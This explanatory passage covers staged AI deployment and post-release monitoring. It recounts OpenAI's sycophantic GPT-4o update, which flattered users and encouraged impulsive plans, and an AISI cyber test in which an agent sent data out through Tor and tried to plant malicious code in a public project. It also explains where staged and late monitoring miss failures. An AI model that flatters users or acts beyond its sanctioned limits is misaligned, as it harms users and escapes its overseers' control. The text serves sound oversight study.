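The 3/*n* limit can help decide how much to expand use at each stage. If a stage with 10,000 uses has no failures, the 95% upper limit is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a next stage of 100,000 uses would produce about 30 failures. In general, a stage *k* times as large as the last failure-free one could produce about 3*k* failures. The shop might accept 30 mistaken £5 refunds, but a company whose agent can delete customers' data should expand in smaller steps.

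The calculation assumes that every failure is detected. If monitoring detects only a share *d* of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(*dn*), so missing half of them doubles the limit. The calculation gives no upper limit for a kind of failure that the monitoring is not designed to detect.

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

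The update did well on the standard tests, including most of those for behaviour. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

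A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI judged the model by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used it. A flattering model can do well on all of these. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the model's training, and later concluded that they had probably made the problem worse. Because the training and the trial shared a bias towards agreeable answers, adding users would have made the results more precise without removing the bias.

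The update also shows a weakness of testing changes one at a time. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

Monitoring after release worked better. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could affect many of them.

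OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give feedback, and it committed to blocking a release over expert testers' concerns even when the metrics looked good. Expert testers can notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure, but their impressions cannot show how common it is.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers also track the highest-risk requests after release, using the same scores as in the forecasts. If the scores climb faster than expected, developers can act before the model produces a harmful answer. Tracking would also reveal some changes in what users ask for, which developers cannot forecast from old requests.

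Reading every transcript closely would be expensive, so monitoring is often done in stages. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further intrusions, it first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by this search, about 2% of the total. A staged search will miss any incident that the first filter does not flag.

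Monitoring can also detect a problem too late. The unsanctioned behaviour in AISI's cyber test began on 25 July 2026, but nobody noticed until 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring then detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then an agent had tried to put malicious code into a public project. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

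A limited release is most useful when the developer can reverse both the release and the harm. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, cannot recall the copies. Withdrawing an agent also does not restore data it has deleted. For harms like these, a developer needs safeguards that work before the first failure, such as approval by a person or permissions that block the action.
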